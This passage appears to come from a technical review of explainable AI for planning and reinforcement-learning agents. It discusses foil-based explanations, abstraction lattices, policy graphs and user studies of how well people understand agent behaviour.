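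4. Tell the user how the actions use these propositions and where the foil breaks down.

The foil Enter, Lift works in only two of the eight models, the one with none of the three propositions and the one with *has key* alone. Restoring either *door unlocked* or *charged* would make it fail. Restoring *door unlocked* requires two changes (an effect of Unlock and a precondition of Enter), while restoring *charged* requires three. The robot therefore answers that it can't enter because the door is locked and that Unlock would open it, without mentioning the battery.

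Users who know more ask different questions and get different answers:

| User's foil | Models where it works | Fact the robot explains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Enter, Lift | 2 | *door unlocked* |
| Charge, Enter, Lift | 4 | *door unlocked* |
| Unlock, Charge, Enter, Lift | 4 | *has key* |
| Take key, Unlock, Enter, Lift | 4 | *charged* |

The same method can handle a foil that works but costs more than the robot's plan. An abstract model gives each action the lowest cost it could have in any of the merged states, so it underestimates the foil's cost. The explainer restores propositions to the model until the foil's cost exceeds the plan's.

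### When the user's level is unknown

The explainer usually can't tell which of the remaining models is the user's. In the first row of the table, for example, the user may or may not know about the key. This doesn't affect the answer, because whether *door unlocked* defeats the foil depends only on the foil's actions, not on which other propositions the user knows. The explainer can therefore assume the least informed user whose model fits the foil. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that the optimal explanation for that user is also optimal for the real one, provided the real user's model is an abstraction of the planner's.

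Users can also hold false beliefs, so the explainer has to treat every proposition in its model as one the user might have wrong. The explanation still defeats the foil because it correctly describes each proposition it mentions, but it may repeat things the user already knows. It also can't correct a belief that the planner has no proposition for. For example, if the user thinks a guard will let the robot in, but the model has no guards, an explanation about the lock may not convince them.

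If designers know that some facts are easier to understand than others, they can arrange the lattice so that the explainer tries the easier ones first. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, demonstrated such a lattice on a robot that puts away groceries. The robot left a jar of sugar for a person to put on a high shelf. When a lay user asked why it didn't finish the job alone, the robot explained that it couldn't reach the shelf. When an expert suggested a particular grasp, it explained that holding the jar that low would make its arm hit the table. The demonstration used only two scripted questions, so it doesn't show how well the robot would judge real users.

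### The cost of finding the shortest explanation

Finding the smallest explanation for one foil is easy, because restoring a single proposition is always enough. Sreedharan and colleagues prove that deciding whether *k* propositions are enough to answer many foils is NP-complete, so this problem is hard in the same sense as choosing the best concepts in Decision-Relevant Selection. The proof again translates a set-covering problem, with each foil as an item and each proposition as the set of foils it defeats.

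A greedy algorithm gives a good approximation. At each step, it restores the proposition that requires the fewest changes per newly defeated foil. Suppose the user of our robot offers the first, second and fourth foils in the table. Restoring the door proposition defeats two of them with two changes, or one per foil. Restoring the battery proposition also defeats two but takes three changes, or 1.5 per foil. The algorithm restores the door first and then the battery, for a total of five changes, the fewest possible.

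The published guarantee is that the greedy explanation's cost is at most ln *k* times the optimum, where *k* is now the largest number of foils that any single proposition defeats. This can't be quite right, because ln *k* is zero when *k* = 1, and every explanation has a positive cost. The standard guarantee for this algorithm replaces ln *k* with 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*, which is about 2.1 for *k* = 4. The guarantee doesn't extend to foils whose only flaw is their high cost, because restoring two propositions together may raise a foil's cost enough when restoring either one alone would not.

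In tests on five standard planning tasks, the greedy algorithm stayed much closer to the optimum than this. With four foils in a planetary rover task, an exhaustive search took 204 seconds and found explanations averaging 10.9 changes. The greedy search took 49 seconds and averaged 11.4. Explaining every missing proposition would have taken 193 changes. The researchers generated the foils by planning in randomly chosen abstract models, so real users' questions might be easier or harder to answer.

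### Does less detail help?

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the benefit of abstraction on 28 students. The students played a version of Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push. Nobody told them this rule. After each invalid move, half saw the full state and model, while the other half saw only the parts that involved a failed precondition.

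The group with abstract explanations finished in 164 seconds on average, compared with 201 for the other group. They also reported a lower workload, 8.4 against 10.1 on a 20-point scale, with the largest difference in mental demand. But the researchers report no significance tests for these differences, and each group had only 14 people. The program picked a failed precondition at random instead of searching the lattice. The study therefore supports leaving out irrelevant detail, but it doesn't test whether the method finds the right level of detail for each person.

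People seem to explain plans in a similar way. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans*, Krarup, Coles and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people why a changed plan was slower or impossible in eight cases, such as a delivery with an unrefrigerated truck. Of the 160 explanations, 151 pointed to at least one detail of the problem that the researchers could remove from the model, such as the rule that meat spoils after 21 minutes. Only 71 of those 151 pointed to just one detail, so an explainer that always gives the fewest facts may be terser than a person.

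### Agents known only through a simulator

Many agents have no list of propositions and preconditions. A video game agent may rely on a neural network, and the only available model of its world may be the game itself. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) builds the parts of a symbolic model needed to answer one question. The method requires a simulator that can run any action in a sampled state.

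The user supplies a vocabulary of concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left". For each concept, the researchers train a classifier that detects whether the concept is true in a given state. The user can provide the training examples.

Suppose our parcel robot has only a simulator, and the user asks why it didn't enter the storeroom. The simulator shows that Enter fails in the hall. The explainer lists the concepts that are false there, say "door unlocked", "charged" and "radio on", because the missing precondition must be among them if the vocabulary covers it. It then samples states close to those in the plan and the foil. If Enter works in a state where the radio is off, the explainer crosses off "radio on", since it can't be a precondition. If it crosses off every concept, it reports that the user's vocabulary can't explain the failure.

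Surviving many samples is good evidence only for a concept that is often false. Let q be the initial probability that a concept is a precondition, and p the share of all states in which it is true. If Enter works in n sampled states and the concept is true in all of them, Bayes' rule gives

confidence = q / (q + (1 − q) pⁿ)

This holds because a real precondition is certain to be true in all n states, while an unrelated concept is true in all of them with probability pⁿ. Starting from q = 0.5, ten samples give a confidence of 0.999 if the concept is true half of the time, but only 0.53 if it is true 99 percent of the time. The full calculation also allows for classifier errors, so a single observation in which the concept appears false lowers the confidence without ruling the concept out.

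The explainer handles costs similarly. For an action in the foil, it looks for a small set of concepts whose presence gives the action a high cost, and uses the lowest cost it has sampled with those concepts present as the action's minimum. In one of the researchers' illustrations, attacking a skull costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. The estimated minimum can be too high if the sample missed a state where the action costs less.

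### Experiments with user concepts

Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on four failing foils in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game about exploring a pyramid, and on variants of Sokoban. They wrote the concepts for the Atari game themselves. For Sokoban, 13 students played the game and described the concepts they thought mattered. This produced 25 concepts for one variant and 38 for another. The classifiers were more than 99 percent accurate.

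The search found the correct precondition or cost in every case, but sometimes with low confidence. For one Atari foil, its confidence was only 0.51 because the missing precondition was true in nearly every state. The method still picked the right concept because it had eliminated all the others after about 100 samples. A user who insisted on high confidence would have received no explanation.

The experiments also treated the concepts as independent of one another, which can be misleading. If the storeroom light comes on whenever the door is unlocked, then "light on" is true every time Enter works, and the simplified calculation would assign as much confidence to the light as to the lock. The general version avoids this by estimating how likely the light is to be on given the other concepts, but it needs more data.

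In a further study, people compared an explanation based on concepts with a shorter one that only named the failing action or listed the cost of each step. They preferred the explanation based on concepts in 19 of 20 comparisons about failures and 16 of 20 about costs, but rated the completeness of the explanations they chose at only 3.5 and 3.2 out of 5, respectively.

Another group played the Sokoban variant with the switch. After an invalid move, 23 players saw the missing precondition and 25 saw a saliency map, which highlights the parts of the image that most affect an agent's choice. Players who saw the precondition took 44 seconds on average, and those who saw the saliency map took 134, a statistically significant difference. The saliency maps highlighted the switch but couldn't show that it had to be on. Saliency maps are a weak comparison for a question about rules, although the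 researchers knew of no other method that could answer it without extra knowledge of the task.

### Simplifying more than the state

A user who knows every relevant fact may still be unable to work through a long plan with uncertain outcomes. In *Explain it as simple as possible, but no simpler*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2025) call this an inferential gap and add three ways to simplify a model besides dropping propositions.

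Suppose the parcel robot's key is lost and its gripper sometimes slips. A user asks why it can't fetch the parcel. The explainer can

- drop the battery from the model
- pretend that the robot can choose the outcome of each uncertain action, so its gripper never has to slip
- replace the goal with an earlier step that every successful plan must include, such as getting into the storeroom
- leave out actions that have no bearing on this step, such as Charge.

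The remaining problem is short, with a locked door and no key. All four changes are optimistic, meaning they can make success look more likely or easier than it is, but never the reverse, as long as the omitted actions couldn't have helped. So if the robot fails in the easier problem, it must also fail in the real one. The explainer then shows the user an example attempt and where it fails.

Users of this framework don't always need to give a complete foil. They can instead ask why no plan works, why the cost is above some limit, or why the chance of success is below one.

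The researchers tested the simplifications on 180 people in six groups. Everyone read about a trip to an airport and an explanation of why it couldn't take less than an hour, then answered questions about how to speed it up. The times below cover only people who gave a right answer.

| Simplifications | Length in characters | People counted, of 30 | Right answers | Average seconds | Satisfied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
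| all four | 1,493 | 27 | 22 | 238 | 85% |
| all but removing chance | 1,805 | 27 | 23 | 281 | 81% |
| all but omitting actions | 2,274 | 27 | 24 | 370 | 81% |
| all but the earlier goal | 2,429 | 24 | 17 | 249 | 67% |
| all but dropping propositions | 3,211 | 24 | 20 | 300 | 67% |
| none | 4,596 | 21 | 18 | 394 | 90% |

The full set of simplifications saved a lot of time. Dropping propositions and omitting actions each made a significant difference, and omitting actions appeared to save more time even though it removed less text. A designer who only refines the state description may therefore be missing an easier way to save time.

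The evidence on understanding is less clear. Sreedharan and colleagues point to a drastic fall in the number of right answers, from 22 with all four simplifications to 18 with none. But as a share of the people counted, right answers rose slightly, from 81 to 86 percent. The researchers excluded anyone who ran out of time or failed a check that they had read the instructions, which removed nine people from the group without simplifications and three from the group with all four. Counting these people as failures gives success rates of 60 percent without simplifications and 73 percent with all four. Satisfaction was highest in the slowest group, perhaps because the long explanation looked impressive.

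Finding a simplification can also be slow. In a version of Zenotravel, a standard planning task about air travel, simplifying the model cut the solving time from 534 seconds to 1.3 seconds, but the search for the simplified model took more than three hours.

### What a foil leaves unexplained

A foil gives the explainer a principled way to choose the level of detail, which the designer of a policy graph lacks. It also limits what the user can learn. The user who asked about going straight into the storeroom now knows about the lock. They might next suggest Unlock, Enter, Lift and learn about the key, but they would need a third question to learn about the battery. A user with no initial expectation might not know what to ask.

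These answers also depend on the planner's model. If the model lists the door as locked when it is open, the explanation will correctly describe why the robot chose its plan but be wrong about the storeroom. The user cannot tell this from the explanation. The same problem arises wherever a simulator differs from the real world.

Most importantly, explaining why foils fail does not describe the agent's general behaviour, however many foils are covered. We can simply print the parcel robot's five-step plan, but a user who wants to know how a driving agent treats pedestrians needs a summary such as a policy graph.

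### The case for one field

Reinforcement learning research has produced many such summaries, while planning research has concentrated on what users misunderstand about the task. Baier, Keane and colleagues (2026), in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, argue that this division merely reflects what information each field has and which problems seem most pressing to it. They want researchers to treat explainable planning, reinforcement learning and robotics as a single problem, and say that none of the methods they survey is, in principle, restricted to one area.

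They give examples of what each field could borrow. Planners can produce plans with hundreds or thousands of steps, which need summarising as much as a learned policy does. Users of learned agents also have false beliefs about the task, but few researchers have adapted the planning methods that correct those beliefs. Roboticists have shown that a machine can move in ways that make its intentions obvious, and have displayed explanations in augmented reality, which could also work for agents without a body.

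Baier and colleagues also list questions that all three fields have barely addressed. Researchers have yet to settle how an agent should explain changing its plan halfway through, or an event that its model didn't include. Explaining can also be one of the agent's actions, so the agent has to decide when to do it. As a next step, Baier and colleagues propose a shared classification of explanations for all three fields.

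The argument is persuasive about the questions, since users don't care whether a planner or a neural network chose the action, but less so about the methods, because each one needs particular information. The lattice requires preconditions and effects, which a recording of a car in traffic doesn't contain. *Bridging the Gap* shows that researchers can transfer the method to agents without a symbolic model if they have a simulator, a set of user concepts and a classifier for each concept. A designer of policy graphs could already follow the paper in asking users which concepts they think matter before choosing the predicates.

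## How the explainee's purpose should settle the choice

The designer of a policy graph has to group the states before anyone asks a question, so the designer has to base the grouping on what the user is likely to want to know. A planner can instead match its level of detail to the question the user asks.

### Explanation as communication

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat an explanation as a message, and judge it by four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed in 1975 for cooperative conversation:

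- Manner: be clear. The explainee has to be able to understand the explanation, which is what the field calls interpretability.
- Quality: be truthful. The explanation has to match what the agent does, which is reliability.
- Quantity: give enough information and no more. This limits the explanation's length.
- Relation: be relevant. Every cause has causes of its own, and the explanation should stop before they cease to matter to the explainee.

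The maxims of manner and quality often conflict. A full account of an agent's code would be perfectly reliable, but few people could follow it, while a simple account may mislead. The researchers' intention measures cover only these two maxims. Their method doesn't measure relevance, and it can't until somebody specifies what the explanation is for.

*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) draws on Tim Miller's 2019 survey of how people explain things to each other. It describes explaining as a social process in which the two sides exchange information until the explainee understands the causes, so the explainee ultimately decides whether the explanation is sound or sufficient. The explainee can decide whether an explanation is sufficient, but not whether it is sound, because a false explanation can fully satisfy them.

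Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also list four purposes, taken from a 2018 survey by Adadi and Berrada. People explain an agent to justify its behaviour to those who may hold someone responsible for it, to control it by finding and correcting flaws, to improve it using the explainee's feedback, or to discover what it has learned.

### What each question needs

A purpose is too broad to determine a grouping, but it leads to questions, and each question makes a definite demand.

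| Question | Purposes it mainly serves | What the grouping needs | What to check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What will it do next? | control, discover | the same action throughout each group | action entropy where the user will ask |
| What is it for? | justify, discover | separate groups for the states where the agent can reach its goal | whether the predicates can express each desire |
| Why not that? | justify, improve | groups in which the agent sometimes took the alternative | how often it did, and with what result |
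| Does this factor change its behaviour? | control, justify | the factor as a predicate, even if certainty doesn't improve | action frequencies with and without the factor |
| What does it fail to notice? | improve, control | distinctions that the agent should make but doesn't | its behaviour against what the developer intended |

When a user asks "Why not that?", the graph has no data on the alternative if the agent never took it. Suppose an agent takes some action once in 200 visits. A state with 50 visits then has only a 22 percent chance of containing an example. Merging four such states raises the chance to 63 percent, but this helps only if the action would have had similar results in all four. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues suggest having the agent try the neglected action more often, which requires control of the agent.

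Average certainty is a very poor guide to choosing predicates when the user wants to know whether a factor changes the policy's behaviour. Suppose a car encounters pedestrians in 1 percent of its driving, and a quarter of those encounters happen at night. It fails to brake for pedestrians 5 percent of the time by day and 20 percent at night. Adding the predicate *night* lowers the average action entropy by only about 0.0003 bits, so a designer who keeps only predicates that noticeably improve certainty would drop it. The explanation would then not show that the car is four times as likely to fail to brake for a pedestrian at night.

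An auditor may need a predicate even if it turns out to make no difference. Montese and colleagues built separate graphs for rainy and dry scenes, which has the same effect as adding *rain* to every state. The car had an attributed intention to approach a stop sign properly 2.0 percent of the time in rain and 2.3 percent in dry weather, and the expected intention was 84.3 percent in both. Without the split, they could not have reported that rain made so little difference. But the 2.0 and 2.3 percent figures also depend on how often the car met a stop sign, so an auditor should also compare what the car did in matching states.

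The usual test for merging states into one group compares how the agent acts in the two halves of the group. This test is unsuitable for a developer who wants to find what the agent fails to notice. If the agent acts the same way in both halves, the test gives no reason to separate them, but acting the same way may be the fault. The recording doesn't show which distinctions the agent should make, so the developer has to supply that knowledge.

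In the driving data, the expected share of failures was 16.4 percent when the car was attributed an intention to let pedestrians cross at a crosswalk. Montese and colleagues suggest that the car may have been steering around people or ignoring those outside its lane, which the single pedestrian predicate can't distinguish from dangerous driving.

### One robot, three explainees

According to Montese's thesis, developers want to verify that a self-driving car works as intended, regulators want to audit and certify it, and insurers want to assess liability after an accident.

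Suppose a hospital robot carries medicine to the wards and returns empty. At each doorway it either goes through or waits. A recording of 1,000 arrivals contains the following:

| In the doorway | Arrivals | Goes | Waits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nobody | 700 | 700 | 0 |
| someone walking through | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| someone in a wheelchair, by day | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| someone in a wheelchair, at night | 10 | 4 | 6 |
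| someone holding the door open for the robot | 60 | 0 | 60 |

A nurse who works beside the robot wants to know whether it will stop and whether medicine is on the way. The predicates *occupied* and *loaded* are enough for this. The load doesn't affect whether the robot waits, but the nurse needs *loaded* to express the desire to deliver medicine.

An auditor checking whether the robot is equally safe for everyone needs *wheelchair* and *night*. The robot drove at a wheelchair user in four of ten cases at night and in none of thirty by day. If the light made no difference, the chance of all four falling at night would be about one in 435. The pattern is much less clear from the average action entropy, which drops only from 0.031 to 0.010 bits when *wheelchair* and *night* are added to *occupied*. The designer might dismiss so small a drop as an artefact of sparse data.

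A developer has heard that the robot is slow and suspects that it doesn't recognise when someone is letting it through. The predicate *held open* lowers action entropy by about 0.001 bits, which is no evidence that the robot's behaviour changes. This result is still useful to the developer, because the robot waited all 60 times when it should have gone.

| Predicates | The nurse | The auditor | The developer |
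| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *occupied*, *loaded* | knows whether medicine is coming | sees 4 unsafe passes in 300, which look like noise | can't separate 60 needless waits from 236 proper ones |
| *occupied*, *wheelchair*, *night* | can't tell whether medicine is coming | sees 4 unsafe passes in 10 | sees the 60 needless waits as caution |
| *occupied*, *held open* | can't tell whether medicine is coming | sees 4 unsafe passes in 240 | sees 60 needless waits in 60 |

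Predicting each group's most frequent action is right 99.6 percent of the time under all three groupings, so predictive accuracy is no basis for choosing between them.

A single graph using every predicate would have 16 abstract states and would split the ten critical arrivals further by the robot's load. It is better to build three graphs from the same recording. This only works if the log contains the light level and who was in the doorway, so someone has to consider what the auditor will need before the recording starts.

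Job titles don't settle the matter either. A nurse who pushes wheelchairs at night needs the auditor's predicates.

### How users extend what they have seen

A user must also apply the explanation to situations it didn't show. This is especially important for policy summaries, which consist of a few examples of what the agent did in particular states. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, studied two ways in which a user might do this:

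- Copying: the user finds similar states among the examples and expects the same action. The researchers model this as imitation learning, in which a program links states by similarity and spreads the known actions along the links.
- Inferring goals: the user works out what the agent finds rewarding, then plans as the agent would. The model for this is inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from behaviour.

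Suppose a user has seen the onion-carrying robot only in the corridor, where it always goes Right. If the user copies the action they saw, they will predict that the robot also goes Right at the pot, but if they have guessed its goal, they will predict that it puts the onion in.

For each model M, the researchers looked for the set T of k examples that maximises

similarity (policy that M reconstructs from T, real policy)

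In simulations on a grid of coloured tiles, a small Pac-Man game and a simulator of HIV treatment, simulated users usually reconstructed the agent's policy best when the program that chose the examples assumed the same model the users followed. There were two exceptions. In Pac-Man, simulated users who inferred goals did about as well with examples chosen for copying. In the HIV task, simulated users who copied came about as close to the agent's long-run reward with examples chosen for inferring goals, although they predicted its actions poorly.

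The researchers then tested 147 people on the grid and the HIV simulator. On the grid, each tile colour had its own reward. In the HIV task, the agent used six blood measurements to choose among four combinations of two drugs. The researchers disguised the names of the measurements. Each participant saw one summary and predicted nine further actions.

| Task | Examples chosen for | Simulated copying | Simulated goal inference | People |
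| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIV | copying | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | inferring goals | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Grid | copying | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Grid | inferring goals | 11% | 100% | 37% |

Random guessing would score 25 percent in the HIV task and 20 percent on the grid. In the HIV task, 78 percent of participants described copying and only one described inferring a goal. Examples chosen for copying helped them significantly. On the grid, 27 percent described inferring goals, 15 percent described copying, and the rest were too vague to classify. Those who inferred goals got 66 percent right, compared with 27 percent for those who copied, but they did equally well with either set of examples.

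The study therefore shows a benefit from matching only for people who copy. On the grid, goal-based examples didn't help people who infer goals, and the HIV task couldn't test whether they do because nearly everyone in it copied. The HIV examples for copying were also separate states, while those for inferring goals came in sequences of three, so some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety of the separate states.

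The participants' own accounts matter just as much for choosing a grouping. Some thought the grid agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that only colour affected its movement. In the HIV task, some compared the shapes of the bar charts. These people were grouping states by their own predicates, which the designer had not anticipated. Named abstract states could help by showing which situations count as alike, but only if users accept those names over the patterns they see.

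For users who infer goals, examples closest to the goal seem to be the most useful. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *The Mirror Agent Model*, describe a robot that announces steps of its plan in the order expected to be most informative about its intention. Participants guessed the goal much sooner with this order than with forward or reverse order. On average, the most informative steps directly changed a predicate in the goal. A grouping that merges the goal states with other states would remove these steps.

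*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) goes further by estimating what the user believes about the agent's rewards after each choice of examples. It still assumes that the user thinks in terms of rewards, which hardly anyone in the HIV task did.

### Asking users what they believe

Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, don't commit to either model. Their program starts with a list of policies that the user might believe the robot follows. It asks the user to predict the robot's action in a few states, choosing those whose answers should best reveal which policy the user has in mind. It then picks examples that should raise the user's belief in the real policy, using the update

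new belief = c × (belief after a correct reading) + (1 − c) × (old belief)

The probability that the user understands an example, c, is estimated from the user's answers so far. If a user considers two policies equally likely, an example on which both agree does not change that belief. An example that fits only the real policy raises the user's belief in it from 0.5 to 0.75 when c is 0.5.

Thirty students learned the behaviour of a simulated robot and then had to relearn it after a "software update". Half saw examples tailored to their answers, and the rest saw examples that weren't. On questions about the robot's objectives, the tailored group scored 86 percent against 71 in a navigation task, and 88 against 77 in a rescue task. Both groups answered the same kinds of quiz, so practice doesn't explain the difference. With 15 people in each group, the sizes of these gains are uncertain.

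In a separate online study, Qian and colleagues told 33 people the robot's objective in words and asked them to predict its actions. On average, participants got only 6 of 12 right in the navigation task and 9 of 12 in the rescue task. Some may not have been paying attention, but the result fits the table of questions above, since a user can know an agent's objective without being able to predict its next action.

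The program often failed to identify what these people believed. In the rescue task, it found the policy they had been told about for 12 of the 33, and for another 7 it chose a different policy that takes the same action in about 96 percent of states. In the navigation task, those counts were 2 and 12. Policies that similar are hard to tell apart from a few answers. The method also assumes that the user's belief is on the list, so it can't represent an idea the designer never thought of.

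### Should explainees choose the vocabulary?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the explainee propose both the discretiser and the desires. This helps clarity because people understand predicates and goals they came up with themselves, but it can also lead them to find what they already believe. The researchers warn that outside ideas about an agent's goals may be "biased or outright wrong", and that people readily see human motives in machines.

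They reply that a guess becomes testable once the explainee writes it as a desire. In the Unident_s kitchen, for example, PPO Agent 1 often put onions in pots but never served soup. Anyone who had written that the agent wanted to serve soup would have seen that guess fail, while someone who had only formed an informal impression from a few episodes might have kept believing it.

Having an algorithm find the goals wouldn't remove the problem. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that goals found from statistics alone may reflect spurious correlations, and that the explainee would still have to work out why the agent should want them. People would probably fall back on the same human motives to explain this.

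The reply is convincing only when a wrong guess makes wrong predictions. In some states of Zhang and colleagues' search-and-rescue task, an engineer would act the same way whether its priority was clearing rubble or exploring rooms. Observing the engineer in those states, however often, can't show which priority it has.

The explainee's vocabulary can make this worse. An observer who sees a cleaning robot stop work and go to its dock will probably assume that its battery is low, an example that Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use. Suppose the robot has actually learned to go to its dock at ten every evening, when its battery is nearly always low. One evening in a hundred, the battery runs low at eight, and the robot keeps cleaning until it runs out of power.

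A recording of 100 evenings has a 37 percent chance of containing no such evening. Even if it contains one, an explainee whose predicates include the battery but not the time will see a desire that the robot fulfils on 99 evenings out of 100, and the exception will look like bad luck. Raising the commitment threshold won't help, because the false desire passes almost any threshold.

The usual revision procedure will not find the mistake either, because it looks for stretches of behaviour with a missing or unfulfilled intention. A false desire that covers most of the behaviour leaves few such stretches, so the better it predicts, the less reason anyone has to look for an alternative.

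How much this matters again depends on the explainee's purpose. The battery explanation is enough for someone who only wants to know when the floor will be free, but it would mislead a developer who fits a larger battery to get longer cleaning, because the robot will still leave at ten.

Explainees should therefore choose the questions and help choose the words, but they shouldn't be the only source of hypotheses. For an audit or a repair, someone else should write down at least one rival desire, add the predicates needed to distinguish it from the explainee's, and look for recorded states where the two desires would lead to different actions. If there are none, they should create one, for instance by draining the cleaning robot's battery at noon. Where nobody can run such a test, the explainee should hear both explanations and be told that the recording doesn't show which is correct.

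## What tests with people have found

A grouping can pass every computed check and still confuse readers, so researchers also test explanations on people. These tests often compare whole methods that differ in labels, layout or wording as well as grouping, so it is hard to tell which difference helped.

### Predicting the next action

CAPS clusters recorded states and labels the clusters with predicates. Liu and colleagues tested it on 163 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker saw one still picture of Mountain Car, in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. Most workers also saw a policy graph. They had to say which node matched the picture and then what the agent would probably do next. Anyone who picked the wrong node learned the right one before the second question.

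| Graph | Workers | Right node | Right action | Both right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| none | 33 | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso | 39 | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| Zahavy and colleagues | 45 | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS | 46 | 78% | 87% | 70% |

According to the paper's abstract, CAPS users got both answers right 80 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for the next best method. The results table gives 70 and 16 percent instead, but CAPS is clearly ahead either way.

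It doesn't follow that CAPS groups states better, because the graphs also differed in how they labeled their nodes. CAPS described its nodes in English, such as "high up on the left slope and moving left slowly", and Zahavy and colleagues' graph used pictures. Topin and Veloso's graph had neither, so it is unsurprising that only one of the 39 workers who used it found the right node.

The second question is a fairer comparison because everyone knew the right node by then. The percentages imply that 10 CAPS users had picked the wrong node and that 8 of them then gave the right action. With Zahavy and colleagues' graph, only 14 of the 26 people who had picked the wrong node did. The CAPS graph was easier to read even for people who had needed help finding the right node. The grouping may explain this, but so may the layout or the way the graph displayed the actions.

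Without a graph, one worker in 33 predicted the car's action correctly, compared with the one in three expected from guessing at random among its three actions. Liu and colleagues chose Mountain Car because a trained agent's behaviour there is counter-intuitive, and most workers probably expected the car to accelerate towards the flag. An explanation can improve predictions less in a task where people already expect the right action.

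Liu and colleagues also varied the size of the CAPS graph by cutting the clustering tree at different heights. The method, predicates and layout stayed the same, so this comes close to varying the grouping alone. They report that the size chosen by their formula gave the best combination of correct answers and low action entropy. People who found the right node got the action right about 90 percent of the time, so the level of abstraction seems to have mattered mainly for finding the node. But this is too little evidence to base a choice of graph size on, because the paper doesn't report how many people saw each size, and the four groups in the table already account for all 163 workers.

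Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, varied how the same grouping of states was presented. Their agent drove a simulated car on a three-lane highway by following a decision tree three questions deep, which sorts all situations into at most eight groups. Each of 231 online participants saw this tree in one of four formats: a diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified text with indented lines, or program code. They watched four short clips and predicted the car's next few actions from five options, first without the explanation and then with it.

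Everyone had the same information, but people with the diagram got about 1.3 more of the four questions right than those with the simplified text, and about 1.1 more than those with the paragraph. Presentation alone can therefore change prediction scores by more than a quarter of the scale, so we can't attribute the differences between CAPS and the other graphs to the grouping.

The best format also depended on the reader. The more computer science experience people had, the worse the two texts did relative to the diagram and the code. One participant called the code "functionally useless" for the task.

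### Recognising what the agent wants

Luss and colleagues tested whether people could tell two Pacman agents apart using explanations from SSX, which groups states by the routes between them and picks out subgoals. They trained one agent to eat all the food and the other to hunt the ghost. Participants had technical backgrounds but weren't necessarily AI experts. Each participant saw 20 explanations and said whether each one came from the eating agent or the hunting agent, or was unclear. The researchers kept 32 responses after removing five apparent duplicates.

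Ten of the explanations came from SSX and showed game boards from each group, with the subgoal highlighted. The other ten came from VIPER, which trains a decision tree to imitate the agent. These showed the tree's rules, along with boards marking where Pacman, the ghost and the pill could be.

People identified the objective significantly more often with SSX than with VIPER (p = 0.01), but the paper shows the accuracy only in a chart. They marked fewer than 5 percent of SSX explanations as unclear, compared with more than 25 percent of VIPER's. If "unclear" counted as a wrong answer, some of the gap in accuracy may reflect how willing people were to guess. They also rated SSX higher for completeness, sufficiency, satisfaction and ease of understanding. Again, the two methods differed in both grouping and display.

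The task suits SSX because a board that shows Pacman closing in on the ghost almost reveals the objective, whereas VIPER's tree groups states by the agent's next action and so is most useful for predicting that action. Participants only had to choose between two objectives that the instructions had already described, although Luss and colleagues present the study as a test of how well people can predict a policy's behaviour. Someone could choose correctly without knowing which way Pacman would turn next. In Qian and colleagues' online study, people knew a robot's objective but often mispredicted its actions.

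People also bring up purposes when nobody asks for them. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to write about a blue car. Each person responded to four prompts:

- describe what the car did
- explain why it took these actions over others to reach its goal
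- explain how the scene influenced it
- describe changes to the scene that would make it act differently.

Even among the plain descriptions, 38 percent mentioned a purpose, such as waiting to let pedestrians cross.

Another 382 people rated the responses to the last three prompts. The researchers averaged the ratings of detail, completeness and satisfaction into one quality score. Responses about goals or influences scored slightly higher than those about changes to the scene. The best predictor of a high score was how strongly the rater thought the response addressed the car's goals, desires or intentions. It made no difference whether the writers believed the car drove itself.

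People rated explanations like "it stopped to let them cross" most highly, which supports choosing predicates that can express desires.

However, Gyevnar and colleagues measured whether people approved of the explanations and did not test understanding. The same people rated both an explanation's quality and how much purpose it contained, so those who liked an explanation may have seen more purpose in it. The purposes were also the writers' own interpretations, so a plausible but false one could have scored just as well.

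The explanations people rate highest may even be the wrong kind for some users. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a simple program that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. Participants were more satisfied with explanations of what would have changed the verdict than with explanations of what had caused it. Gyevnar and colleagues say the first kind also helps people predict what simple systems will do. That kind scored lowest for the blue car, but it might still be useful to someone who wants to predict what the car will do.

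### Confidence, trust and preference

In the second CAPS study, Liu and colleagues sent an online tool to 50 students at Wake Forest University. The students rated their confidence that they understood the agent from 0 to 3. They then saw a CAPS graph that also gave the remaining steps and the probability of failure at each node. After three questions about the graph, they could ask up to three "what if" questions, and then they rated their confidence again. They did this for Mountain Car and Gridworld, a simpler task.

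| Task | Students | Confidence rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gridworld | 51 | 29% | 51% | 20% |
| Mountain Car | 44 | 48% | 34% | 18% |

The abstract instead reports that 68.2 percent of users gained confidence. That is 30 of the 44 students in the Mountain Car row, nine more than the table shows. The figure may include students who began at the highest level and stayed there.

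Even the smaller gains may not be due to the "what if" answers. The students gave their first rating before they reached the page with the graph, and no comparison group saw the graph without those answers.

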